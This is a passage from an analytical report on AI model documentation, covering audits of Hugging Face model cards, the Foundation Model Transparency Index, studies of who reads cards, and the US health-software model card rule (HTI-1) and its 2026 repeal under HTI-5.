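| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

If 42.8% of the models had a card and 17.4% of those cards had a limitations section, then only about 7.5% of all models had a card with a limitations section. Cards for the most popular models were more likely to have this section, but most still lacked it.

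A keyword search shows only that a section exists, and some of these sections contained very little. Evaluation sections tended to give one average score for a whole test set, which can hide the differences between groups that Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to reveal. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appeared to come from tools that train a model and write part of its card automatically. Developers had apparently decided to write about the subject in the other 97, or 0.3% of the 32,111 cards.

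The fill rate for training sections was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, and the rate for environmental sections was also rising, but the rates for the other sections were falling.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, about 25 times as many as in the 2022 audit. Of these, 67% had a model card. The median card was 238 words long, and the shortest had 11 characters.

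Some of the increase probably comes from cards generated by software. Many models on the site are derivatives, made by fine-tuning or compressing an existing model. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives almost always have a card, but about 30% of those cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". On average, the original model's card is about twice as long as the derivative's.

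The card for a fine-tuned model can reasonably be shorter, because it does not need to repeat everything the original developer wrote. However, the original card does not describe the fine-tuner's changes.

The share of models with a card has gone up, but the sections on risk may have barely changed. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 Hugging Face models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a system. Software could extract a licence for 73% of the models, the training datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. The limitations figure is almost the same as in 2022, although the two studies used different samples and methods.

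These extraction figures may be unreliable. The study also records 0% for intended use and for ethical considerations, which can't be right, since many cards have sections on both. The tool probably failed to recognise those sections, and it may have missed some limitations sections as well.

Other recent audits give very different results depending on how much they require. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% of a sample of 100 cards included evaluation metrics, compared with the 15% that had an evaluation section in 2022. But over 80% of the sample had no information on how to interpret the model's decisions. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked 500 models by hand and found that 91% lacked complete information about uses. A card with one sentence on intended use would count as mentioning the subject but not as complete, so these percentages can't be compared to show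 a trend.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on January 11, 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% of them included some safety information. A keyword search found terms related to harmful bias in only 183 cards. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often give a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing any test or any failure that the developers had seen.

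### What good cards leave out

Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten model cards with a list of 43 ethical requirements, drawn mainly from 26 published guidelines on AI ethics. Five of the cards were from models that were trending in early 2025. They also included five that earlier studies had praised, because the best cards might be much better than typical ones.

The five praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, the five trending cards covered 11, and all ten combined covered 15. Every card described the quality of the data, training or results and referred the reader to further documentation. None explained how a person could interpret or override the model's predictions, and the cards contained almost nothing on how the developers had looked for bias. None discussed a trade-off between competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness.

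This comparison makes developers look more negligent than they were. By the researchers' count, the original model card proposal covers only 20 of the 43 requirements, so a developer could complete every field and still miss more than half. Some of the other requirements suit a finished product better than a model. For example, the developer of a general language model can't say how a bank will tell its customers that they are talking to a machine, because that is the bank's decision.

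Still, the cards omitted some of the information that the form does ask for. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see model cards merely as marketing tools, which would explain why capabilities get so much space. If so, people who want to know whether a model is safe to use would have little reason to read the cards.

### The largest developers

Counts on Hugging Face give a student's first experiment the same weight as a model that millions of people use. The Foundation Model Transparency Index focuses on large companies. It scores each company on whether it discloses 100 facts about its main model, in a model card or anywhere else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

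The fall from 58 to 41 partly reflects a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter requirements for several of the facts and scored some companies for the first time. But some companies also withdrew information. Even AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its main model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

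IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score is evidence against the claim that developers of generative models cannot answer the questions, at least for the facts on this list. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more open than those selling to the public. One plausible reason is that business customers, unlike people using a chatbot at home, can ask for documentation before signing a contract.

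### Whether a better card brings more downloads

Developers on Hugging Face can see how often people download their models, so more downloads could be a reward for documenting them. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 10% of models by downloads with the bottom 80%, after excluding new models, small ones and any with fewer than two likes. The median model card was 451 words long in the top group and 234 in the bottom group.

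The two groups overlap more than these medians suggest. The researchers report a Cliff's delta of 0.296, which is the chance that a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one, minus the chance that it has a shorter one. If ties are rare, the popular model has the longer card in about 65% of such pairs. Card length was still the most useful of the 26 features they gave to a program that predicted which models were popular.

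Wu and colleagues say these findings don't show that longer cards cause downloads. A famous laboratory will attract users whatever it writes, and it has staff to write a good card. Developers may also improve a card after a model becomes popular, because users keep asking the same questions.

Among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how often the documentation mentioned safety and governance. The variation depended instead on which company had written the documentation. This is compatible with the earlier finding that downloads and documentation are related, because that study counted all the words in a card and Chae and colleagues counted only terms about risk. The findings would both be true if people choosing a model cared about the code examples and ignored the warnings. Wu and colleagues read 18 popular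 cards and found that 17 contained code, while 12 mentioned intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

Testing whether a card makes a difference by itself requires adding cards to models that lack them, which *What's documented in AI?* did in November 2022. The researchers chose 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded but had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a new card for each, averaging about 600 words. For comparison, they randomly picked 92 similar models and left their cards unchanged. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after adding the new cards.

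| | Models | Change in weekly downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cards, uploaded in the week of November 7 | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Comparison models for that week | Not given separately | +2.4% | +0.5% to +4.4% |
| New cards, uploaded in the week of November 14 | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |
| Comparison models for that week | Not given separately | No significant change | Not given |

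The new cards made no visible difference to downloads in the larger batch, but downloads rose by almost a third in the smaller one. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, because fewer people were looking for models. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. A few models in the smaller batch may have become popular for some other reason, which can easily move the average of a group of 16.

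The preprint's abstract cautiously describes the experiment's result as a moderate correlation, while the journal version's abstract leaves the experiment out. The experiment is still one of the few attempts to test the benefit to writers directly. It also measured writing time, which averaged 40 minutes per new card, compared with the 24 to 39 hours that Piorkowski and colleagues' teams reported for three of their FactSheets. An experienced writer can evidently produce a readable page quickly, but 40 minutes is too short to run new tests on how a model treats different groups.

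Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that anyone had read the cards. A new card contains words that a search engine can find, so more people may come across the model and download it without reading the card. Software also downloads models automatically, for example each time a company restarts an application. And downloads can fall when people use cards as the inventors of model cards hoped, such as when a bank reads about a model's poor results in Spanish and picks another one.

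Automatic downloads could hide a large effect of better cards on people. Suppose software makes 950 of a model's 1,000 weekly downloads and people make the other 50. If a better card persuades 40% more people to download the model, the total rises by 2%, to 1,020. That is about the increase the first batch showed, and it would be very hard to tell apart from chance. Page visits would be a better measure than downloads, and time spent on each section would be better still.

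### Four kinds of reader

Whether anyone reads these documents depends on which readers you mean. If the bank in the earlier examples finishes the model card for its loan model, four kinds of reader might open it, each wanting something different.

| Reader | What they want to know | Evidence about this reader |
|---|---|---|
| A developer choosing a model, such as an engineer in the bank's credit-card team | Will it work on our data, and how do we run it? | Download figures, interviews and two small experiments |
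| An end user, such as a credit officer or an applicant | What does this score mean, and can I trust it? | One study of analysts; very little on people the model judges |
| An internal reviewer, such as the bank's risk staff | Did the team test it well enough to launch? | Interviews, mostly about other subjects |
| An outside overseer, such as a regulator or consumer group | Who could this hurt, and who is responsible? | One study of 19 people |

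#### Developers choosing a model

Some developers skip the card and learn by trying the model, as one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees preferred to do. This is sensible if they mainly want to know how well a model works. *Model Hubs and Beyond* reports that good documentation does not reliably indicate good performance, so a developer who wants the best model still has to test several.

But a test on the developer's own data can't show whether the people in the training data consented, or which groups were missing from it. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, studied what happens when engineers have this information. She gave 23 participants a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a task. Eleven also received a datasheet.

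The participants who had a datasheet opened it and referred to it. They also mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one. This is better evidence of use than any download figure, because Boyd could watch people reading. It is also some of the best evidence that documentation can benefit people other than the writer (*B*).

But the experiment used a completed datasheet and a small group of people who knew a researcher was listening. At work, an engineer would first have to find a datasheet, and it would often lack the relevant answers. Noticing a problem earlier also only helps if the engineer can then choose different data.

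#### End users

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied people who use models in their jobs but have no formal training in machine learning. The researchers first asked ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics to criticise an ordinary model card and a sketch of an interactive one. All ten doubted that a non-expert would understand the ordinary card or know what to do with it.

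The researchers then built a working interactive card and showed it, along with an ordinary card from Hugging Face, to 20 analysts from fields such as finance, insurance and education. Both cards described a model that judges whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. To understand the ordinary card properly, a reader also had to consult the card for the model that this one was based on.

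After looking at the ordinary card, eight of the 20 analysts could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it did some general kind of text classification, two confused it with the model it was based on, one mistook the training dataset for the model, and one gave no answer. Another three were right but unsure. These analysts had volunteered for an hour-long session and were paid $125, so a busy person would probably do worse.

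The interactive card let readers type in their own sentences, see how accurate the model was for different groups, and challenge its answers. It also put a plain summary at the top, explained technical terms, and warned readers when a group was too small for its result to mean much. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. Several of these improvements did not depend on interactivity, so anyone writing an ordinary card could copy the summary and the plain language with little effort.

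The analysts got much less from the parts about ethics. Only four thought the examples designed to raise ethical problems could start a discussion. One asked how they were supposed to know what an unintended use was. Another had read "bias" as a technical term about how closely a model fits its training data, unrelated to discrimination. Two objected to more guidance on ethics and safety because it might make readers feel safer than they should.

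Some readers would not have relied on the card in any case. A finance director said it "would not be my only data point", because depending on it alone would be a quick way to lose your job. This caution is reasonable, since the model's developer writes the card. It also limits how much a better card can achieve, because careful readers will check the important claims anyway.

Another analyst would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching for the main point. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, 40 seconds is enough to read about 160 words, roughly a third of the median card for a popular model. Limitations often come near the end of the card.

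Crisan and colleagues designed the interactive card themselves, so participants may have been polite about it. They also asked people to read the cards, so the study shows what readers understand but not how many would have opened a card on their own. Unlike the analysts in the study, a loan applicant can't choose whether to use a model and will probably never see the loan model's card, although Mitchell and colleagues included people affected by a model's decisions among the card's intended readers.

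#### Internal reviewers

The best evidence that AI documentation has regular readers comes from inside companies. Nearly all the readers in Piorkowski et al.'s study liked the FactSheets that their coworkers had designed for them, and the ethics staff in Ahlawat et al.'s study relied on documents when they reviewed products before launch.

Some of the analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study also expected to use cards this way. One, who worked in information technology, said that getting approval to bring in a machine-learning tool meant going through "so many hoops", and that the interactive card would be "a godsend". Eighteen of the 20 analysts said, without being asked, that the card would help them share information with others. These were predictions about a prototype they had just seen, so they are weaker evidence than the accounts of actual reviews.

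Internal reviewers, unlike other readers, can send an incomplete document back. If a bank's risk staff find an empty section on error rates, they can refuse to approve a loan model until somebody fills it in. Someone on Hugging Face who finds the same gap can only leave a comment or choose another model. However, the accounts of internal review come from reviewers and writers in a small number of companies, and the interviews include no figure for how often reviewers change a decision because of something in a document.

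#### Outside overseers

Kawakami and colleagues interviewed 19 people outside the technology industry between July and October 2023 and asked them to judge these documents. Thirteen worked for civil society organisations and six were legal experts involved in AI regulation. All but three of the 19 were based in the United States. Each chose a type of document from a list that included model cards and datasheets, then read a completed example while thinking aloud.

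The participants valued the documents but thought they often answered the wrong questions. A model card for face recognition might report that the system works equally well for everybody, while a community group is worried about police using it at all. One researcher said, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Participants wanted to know who had decided the problem needed an AI system, what the company rewarded its staff for, and how much it paid the people who labelled the data.

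They were also suspicious about which documents companies chose to publish. A company can release a careful model card for a low-risk system and publish nothing about a controversial one, where outside criticism would be most useful. Several thought companies used the documents to argue that they did not need stricter regulation.

Others doubted that disclosing a problem would help fix it. One participant read a note on the limitations of a product that detects emotion in text, and thought they were so serious that the company should not have been selling it. Participants also objected to wording that seemed to make users responsible for avoiding harm, such as a warning to use the model carefully, which looked to them like a way to protect the company.

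All three researchers worked at Microsoft during the study, and some people they invited refused to take part in research funded by a technology company. The participants may therefore have been friendlier to the industry than overseers in general, which makes their criticism more striking. But the study only recorded their opinions of examples the researchers supplied. It didn't measure how often regulators or campaign groups open a model card during an investigation, or whether the card affects what they do next. Clinicians using AI in American hospitals are a special case because a federal rule gave them a right to see certain facts.

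### How thin documents and missing readers could reinforce each other

If sparse documents put readers off and a lack of readers discourages writers, documents can stay sparse and unread, even though readers and writers would both be better off with good documents that people used.

A simple calculation shows how this could start. Let *q* be the chance that a card answers the reader's question, *s* the time the answer would save, and *t* the time it takes to look. Opening the card is worthwhile when

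*q* × *s* > *t*.

Readers may stop checking model cards even when some of them have useful answers. Suppose an engineer wants to know a model's limitations. If checking the card takes 2 minutes and a useful answer saves 20, checking is worthwhile when at least one card in ten has the answer. In 2022, 17.4% of cards had a limitations section. If half of those sections were useful, the chance of finding an answer would be 8.7%, and the engineer would save time on average by going straight to testing the model. The times and the share of useful sections are invented for illustration.

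This also hurts the writer of an excellent card, because the engineer can't know it is excellent without opening it. The engineer could judge by the developer's name instead. Chae and colleagues found that the style and depth of documentation depend heavily on which company wrote it, so an engineer who has found one company's cards useful can open those and ignore the rest. That gives a well-known company a reason to write good cards, but it does little for a first-time developer.

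Some evidence suggests that readers' responses affect writers' commitment to documentation. Two developers in Tang and colleagues' study lost faith in their ethics sections when nobody responded, and an employee in Chang and Custis's study said that expecting questions from colleagues kept the writing careful.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a larger example. For its 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what they had already published. Fourteen companies did so, and on average they made new information public on about 17 of the 100 facts. They could evidently have published this information earlier, but did so only after a reader asked. Wan and colleagues think that large companies mainly want to avoid a particularly low ranking, so fear of embarrassment may have mattered more than feeling useful to somebody.

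The claim about readers has less support. Developers say they skip cards, but it isn't clear that disappointment with earlier cards is the reason. The open-source habit of relying on short notes and conversation could also explain it. A platform could test whether disappointment is the reason by showing some users only well-completed cards for a few months and checking whether they then opened more cards than other users did.

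The pattern of blanks fits the loop but has other explanations. Code examples and training details are common, and a developer choosing a model would look for them. Limitations are rarer, which could be because few people read about them. But they are also harder to write. *What's documented in AI?* cites Hugging Face user research that found the sections on limitations and uses to be the most difficult. Derivative models also add to the number of short cards because software wrote their cards.

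More readers do not always lead to fuller documents, either, because some of them may be opposing lawyers, as in the Nvidia case. One of Kawakami and colleagues' participants similarly said that legal departments may not want a company to admit it knows about harms. The loop therefore seems most plausible for facts that help a colleague or customer and carry little legal risk, such as how to run the model or which languages it handles badly.

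## The United States model card rule for health software and its repeal

Since January 2025, a United States rule has required makers of certified health-record software to give users the equivalent of a model card for each predictive tool they supply with it. The requirement ends on December 28, 2026. According to published summaries of the decision, the regulator concluded that clinicians seldom opened the cards and that the benefits did not justify the cost. Cost and readership are both hard to measure in studies of voluntary forms.

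The regulator is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Joining is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some programmes under Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people. Vendors that want to sell to hospitals therefore have a strong reason to comply, and losing certification acts as the penalty *p* for leaving the form empty.

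### What vendors had to disclose

ONC (2024) published the rule, known as HTI-1, in January 2024. It revised the requirements for "decision support interventions", features that help clinicians make choices, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Vendors had until December 31, 2024 to provide the information (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

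For predictive tools, the rule listed 31 facts, called source attributes. A few, such as who developed a tool and who funded it, came from an earlier rule on decision support. HTI-1 added many more, and vendors had to describe them in plain language. The table shows some attributes with invented answers for a sepsis alert.

| Attribute | What the vendor might write | Decision it could affect |
|---|---|---|
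| Developer and funding source | "Built and paid for by the record vendor" | How far to trust the vendor's own tests |
| Output and intended use | "A risk score from 0 to 100 for adult inpatients" | Which wards should have the alert |
| Out-of-scope use | "Children and maternity patients" | Which wards should not |
| Training and test data | "400,000 admissions to six city teaching hospitals" | Whether a rural hospital should run its own test first |
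| Use of demographic data | "Uses age and sex, but not race" | What a discrimination review should look at |
| Validation and performance | "Caught 70% of cases; one alert in five was correct" | Whether nurses can cope with the false alarms |
| Maintenance and monitoring | "We recheck accuracy every year" | Who will notice if the tool gets worse |

A hospital would mostly use these answers before switching the tool on. A nurse responding to an alert might want to know that the tool was not designed for maternity patients, but has little use for the number of admissions in the training data.

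The certification requirement separated the people who choose tools from the people who receive alerts. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software had to let "a limited set of identified users" activate the tools. This group would be small at any hospital, and its members had the most reason to read the attributes.

Vendors also had to apply risk management to their predictive tools, including monitoring for drift, a loss of accuracy as patients or medical practice change.

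Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applied to health-software developers when they supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software. Under this description, a start-up that sold a hospital a separate program would not have had to provide the 31 attributes, even if the program did the same job.

### From promotion to repeal

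ONC initially encouraged clinicians to use the new information. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians*, published in December 2024, advised them to tell their managers and software vendors, "show me the source attributes!"

On December 22, 2025, when the model card requirements had been in force for less than twelve months, HHS (2025) announced a proposal called HTI-5 to cut back the certification programme. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* says the proposal would "fully remove" the model card requirements.

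The policy behind the proposal predated it. ONC's final rule cites an executive order on deregulation that appeared in the Federal Register on February 6, 2025, about five weeks after vendors had to start providing the attributes. There had been little time to collect evidence about model cards, and the order did not depend on any. The ACR (American College of Radiology) summarised the proposal's aims in its comments as reducing burden and complying with a second order, on removing barriers to AI. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* says ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

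ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. ONC had dropped many of the proposed cuts, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) and other reports, but it kept the one that affected model cards.

| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification criteria removed, out of 60 | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
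| Criteria left alone | 19 | 39 |
| Privacy and security criteria | Remove all 13 | Keep |
| Model card requirements | Remove | Remove |
| Estimated savings from the whole rule | $1.53 billion | $1.55 billion |

*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that vendors no longer have to display the model card attributes, keep them up to date or meet the federal requirements on managing the risks of their tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, apart from a few amendments that follow on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews major rules for Congress.

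### Whether clinicians opened the cards

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post that regrets the repeal, lists three reasons that ONC gave for it:

- clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care;
- the burden of compliance discouraged investment;
- the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination.

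Gayed (2026) welcomes the repeal in an investor newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, and describes ONC's reasoning in similar terms. According to Gayed, clinicians under pressure made little use of the cards, and ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost.

Both accounts say that use was low ("rarely", "little use") but give no figures. The finding is still easy to believe, because a nurse with a possible sepsis case has even less time to read than the impatient analyst in Crisan and colleagues' study. HIMSS notes that vendors could also meet the requirement with a link out of the software, which would have taken the nurse away from the patient's record.

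However, a document that rarely changes should be expected to have a low opening rate. Suppose a nurse sees five sepsis alerts a shift and works 150 shifts a year, for a total of 750 alerts. If the nurse reads the card once and remembers that the tool is unreliable for maternity patients, the software will record one opening per 750 alerts, or 0.13%. The rate could be this low even if every nurse in the hospital had read the card, so it is not evidence of neglect by itself. A fairer measure would be the share of nurses who had ever opened the card, or who could say which patients the tool was not meant for.

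A "lack of demonstrated clinical utility" is also a weaker finding than it sounds, because it could mean either that researchers looked for a benefit to patients and found none, or that nobody had looked. After less than a year, it is more likely that nobody had looked, since a study of patient outcomes would have needed time to recruit hospitals, collect results and compare them with results from hospitals without the cards. A comparison group would also have been hard to find, because the duty applied to every certified vendor at once.

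Still, it seems reasonable to expect some evidence of benefit from a rule that makes companies spend money. ONC had predicted that clinicians would want the attributes and had publicly told them to ask. If few did, the prediction was wrong, and supporters of the cards needed another reason to keep them.

### What the requirement cost

The published savings are for the whole rule. Pennic reports a figure of $108.1 million a year from 2027, continuing indefinitely, which HHS converts to a single sum by discounting future savings at 7% a year:

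$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 = about $1.54 billion.

Rounded, this is the $1.55 billion in the headlines. It is the present value of savings that continue forever, so the industry will not have the full amount to spend any time soon. The eCQI Resource Center's *HHS Releases the HTI-5 Proposed Rule* estimates that the proposal would have saved developers 1.4 million hours in the first year. Like the dollar figure, this estimate covers all the changes together.

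The average saving per criterion is not much use for estimating what the model card change saves. Dividing the estimated savings by the 21 criteria that HTI-5 removes or revises gives about $5 million a year for each. But the final rule removes 20 fewer criteria than the proposal and has a slightly higher estimate of savings, so either some criteria cost far more than others or ONC changed its method.

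The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so even if model cards accounted for the whole $108.1 million, which they can't, the cost would be about $18,000 per hospital per year. Hospitals would notice that amount, but it is small compared with the cost of running a health-record system.

Gayed emphasises the cost of building and maintaining a screen for clinicians to read. Some vendors may have built an elaborate one, but a link was enough to meet the rule, so the screen need not have been the expensive part. Finding the facts and keeping them current may have taken longer, as with IBM's FactSheets.

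The argument about investment is strongest for small vendors. If a screen and the first set of answers cost $200,000, a vendor with 500 hospitals as customers would pay $400 per customer, while one with ten customers would pay $20,000 per customer. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), makes a more general argument of this kind, that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give healthcare providers more choice.

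The cards might also help small vendors, though. A hospital that has never heard of a vendor could compare that vendor's sepsis tool with the market leader's on the same 31 facts. Without a standard list, the hospital may simply trust the better-known company.

According to Gayed, ONC also pointed out that the requirement affected a relatively limited group of developers. This is an odd reason to remove it, because the total burden was probably modest if few companies had to comply. Many hospitals could still have benefited, since one large vendor's tools run in many of them.

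The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make health-record software, said on the day of the release that it was pleased ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Its statement did not mention model cards, so it does not show how burdensome its members found the requirement.

### The readers the opponents had in mind

The California Attorney General (2026) wrote to ONC in February to oppose removing the model card requirement. The letter describes the requirement as a response to the spread of automated tools trained on health records, and compares the attributes to a nutrition label.

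The comparison with nutrition labels supports arguments both for and against the repeal. Many shoppers never read the label, which is roughly what ONC found about clinicians and model cards. But labels also serve shoppers with allergies, dietitians who plan school meals and journalists who compare brands. Removing labels because most shoppers don't read them would ignore the people who do.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the issue opposed the removal. Comments are a poor guide to general opinion, since people who are content with a proposal have less reason to write. More usefully, some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. These teams are internal reviewers, whereas ONC had looked at end users, another of the four kinds of reader a model card might have.

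Before buying a sepsis tool, a hospital committee could use the attributes to check whether the vendor had tested it on patients like the hospital's own. A year later, the committee could compare the accuracy of the alerts on its wards with what the vendor had reported. A count of how often clinicians opened a card during care would miss both uses.

There is some evidence that hospitals did this. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide for academic medical centres, lists the attributes as a required item when a hospital adopts a new clinical AI tool. It adds that the rule led several major centres to adopt the model card as a standard format in their AI governance. Such centres are the most likely to have an AI committee, and a checklist does not show how carefully anyone read the answers or whether they turned any tools down.

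The guide also says hospitals must be able to supply all 31 attributes for tools they built themselves. This goes further than Covington's description, which places the duty on software developers. If hospitals followed the guide, the rule also changed what they documented about their own tools, and the repeal may end that influence.

A calculation shows why use by committees matters so much. Suppose a vendor's sepsis tool runs in 200 hospitals. The vendor spends 36 hours writing the card, the average for the two finished FactSheets in Piorkowski and colleagues' study, and another 200 hours on the screen. If each committee that uses the card saves four hours of questions and answers, the card saves more time than it takes once

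236 ÷ 4 = 59 hospitals

use it, or about 30% of the total. Everything except the 36 hours is invented. But the card could be worth having even if no nurse ever opened it, and it could be a waste if only ten committees did. To know which, ONC would have needed to find out what committees were doing.

### Whether other rules fill the gap

ONC's third reason was that other rules already cover safety. But *Nonalgorithmic* argues that many of the tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the rule against discrimination would apply to them.

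This argument is harder to accept because ONC itself had said, in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians*, that the information vendors had to provide could help clinicians comply with the discrimination rule. To judge whether a risk score treats Black patients fairly, a hospital needs to know whether the score uses race and how the vendor tested it. After December 28, the hospital will still have to avoid discrimination, but the vendor will no longer have to supply those facts for certification.

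The FDA argument is stronger for tools that the FDA reviews. A vendor that has already given the FDA its test results has some reason to object to preparing them again for another regulator, but those results do not help a hospital committee that cannot see them.

Nonalgorithmic also uses a Medicare pilot called WISeR to argue for outside checking. In the pilot, AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments in six states. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. They therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. These figures became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained government records through a lawsuit.

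The WISeR figures are good evidence for monitoring but fairly weak evidence for model cards. A card written before the pilot might have disclosed who paid for the tool, and Nonalgorithmic notes that the vendors earn part of their money from savings on denials. But the reversal rate came from comparing the AI's decisions with people's decisions after the tool was in use. For health-record software, the part of HTI-1 closest to such monitoring was the risk management requirement. That requirement did not depend on nurses opening a card, so low readership is not an argument against it, but ONC removed it along with the attributes.

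### Small hospitals and their contracts

Hospitals can still ask vendors for the 31 attributes. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing them into purchase agreements and requiring new answers with every model update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, because a vendor would not want to lose the sale.

A small rural hospital might not have the bargaining power to make a vendor explain its AI, and ONC accepted this argument when it decided to keep the privacy and security criteria. Gayed reports that healthcare providers feared having to check privacy and security features themselves, and that small and rural providers were the most worried because they had the least power to require those features in a contract. Gayed thinks the distinction is sensible, since buyers can't easily verify security, whereas the market can determine how a vendor explains its AI. But a rural hospital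 can't easily verify what data a sepsis model was trained on either, so it depends at least as much on the vendor's word.

The repeal may not save vendors as much work as they expect. Each hospital may now ask for something different, as the suppliers' clients did in Chang and Custis's study. If 200 hospitals each send a questionnaire about the same sepsis tool, answering them could take longer than maintaining one card. Vendors might then keep using the old list of attributes so that they have something to send.

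What vendors do in 2027 should be more informative than the rule's time in force, which will have been just under two years. Many hospitals will not have chosen a new health-record system in that time, so their procurement teams will have had little occasion to use the cards. If vendors keep updating the cards without a legal duty, customers must be asking for them, and vendors benefited more from writing them than ONC assumed. If the cards disappear and large hospitals start demanding the same facts in contracts, the cards had readers whom ONC overlooked. Silence from small hospitals would be harder to interpret, because they may want the information but know they can't make a vendor provide it.

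## Whether tools, reminders or obligations overcome the reluctance

The repeal of the health-software rule will show what vendors document when they are not required to. Researchers can also introduce a tool, reminder or obligation and check whether the forms improve. Each explanation for the reluctance predicts a different result.

If effort is the obstacle, software that finds the facts and writes the text should produce fuller forms without any pressure on the writer. If writers gain nothing from the forms, they will probably ignore the software even if it is free, but respond to an obligation. If the answers do not exist, neither remedy should help much, and the sections on bias and harm will probably contain little until developers have better tests and guidance. If practitioners don't realise that a question applies to them, as Nahar and colleagues' stories of harm suggested, a well-timed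 reminder might be enough.

If software cuts *c* almost to zero, even someone whose *b* is very small should complete a card. A rise in the number of cards would therefore fit both the effort explanation and the incentive explanation. Looking at which sections improve is more informative.

### A label, a free toolkit and a reminder

Hugging Face labels each model's description file "Model Card" and publishes lessons on writing one, but does not check the contents. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) examined whether such encouragement had worked. The researchers sampled 50 cards from the 370 Hugging Face models with more than 5,000 downloads a month. They found only 24 GitHub projects that had chosen to follow the model card proposal, and used Google to find 28 cards published by companies. For comparison, they added 30 GitHub projects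 that shared a model without mentioning model cards.

Of the 22 types of information checked for, 18 were missing from more than half of the 132 documents. Only 35% mentioned bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% gave a measurement to support what they said. The standard was low. For example, one company's card said only that its developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data.

The Hugging Face cards covered about as much as the documents that never mentioned model cards, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. The company cards and the 24 GitHub cards covered more, but their writers had either chosen the format or worked for an employer that may have required it, so the format itself may not explain the difference. The searches missed cards that companies kept private, so 28 is a minimum.

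Google released a free Model Card Toolkit in 2020 that can transfer test results from a developer's code into a card. Bhat and colleagues found one public project that had used it. They suspect that the toolkit automated the wrong part of the job, because it could report statistics but the developer still had to write about intended uses and ethical concerns. If they are right, the toolkit's low use is not good evidence against the effort explanation.

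Their own tool, DocML, helps users write those sections but doesn't write them itself. Data scientists often work in notebooks, which mix code, results and notes. DocML adds a panel beside the notebook that lists the sections of a model card. Pointing at a section's title brings up a short explanation, and some titles have links to good examples. When the user exports the card, DocML lists any empty sections. It also links sections to the code they describe, so that someone who changes the code can find the text to update.

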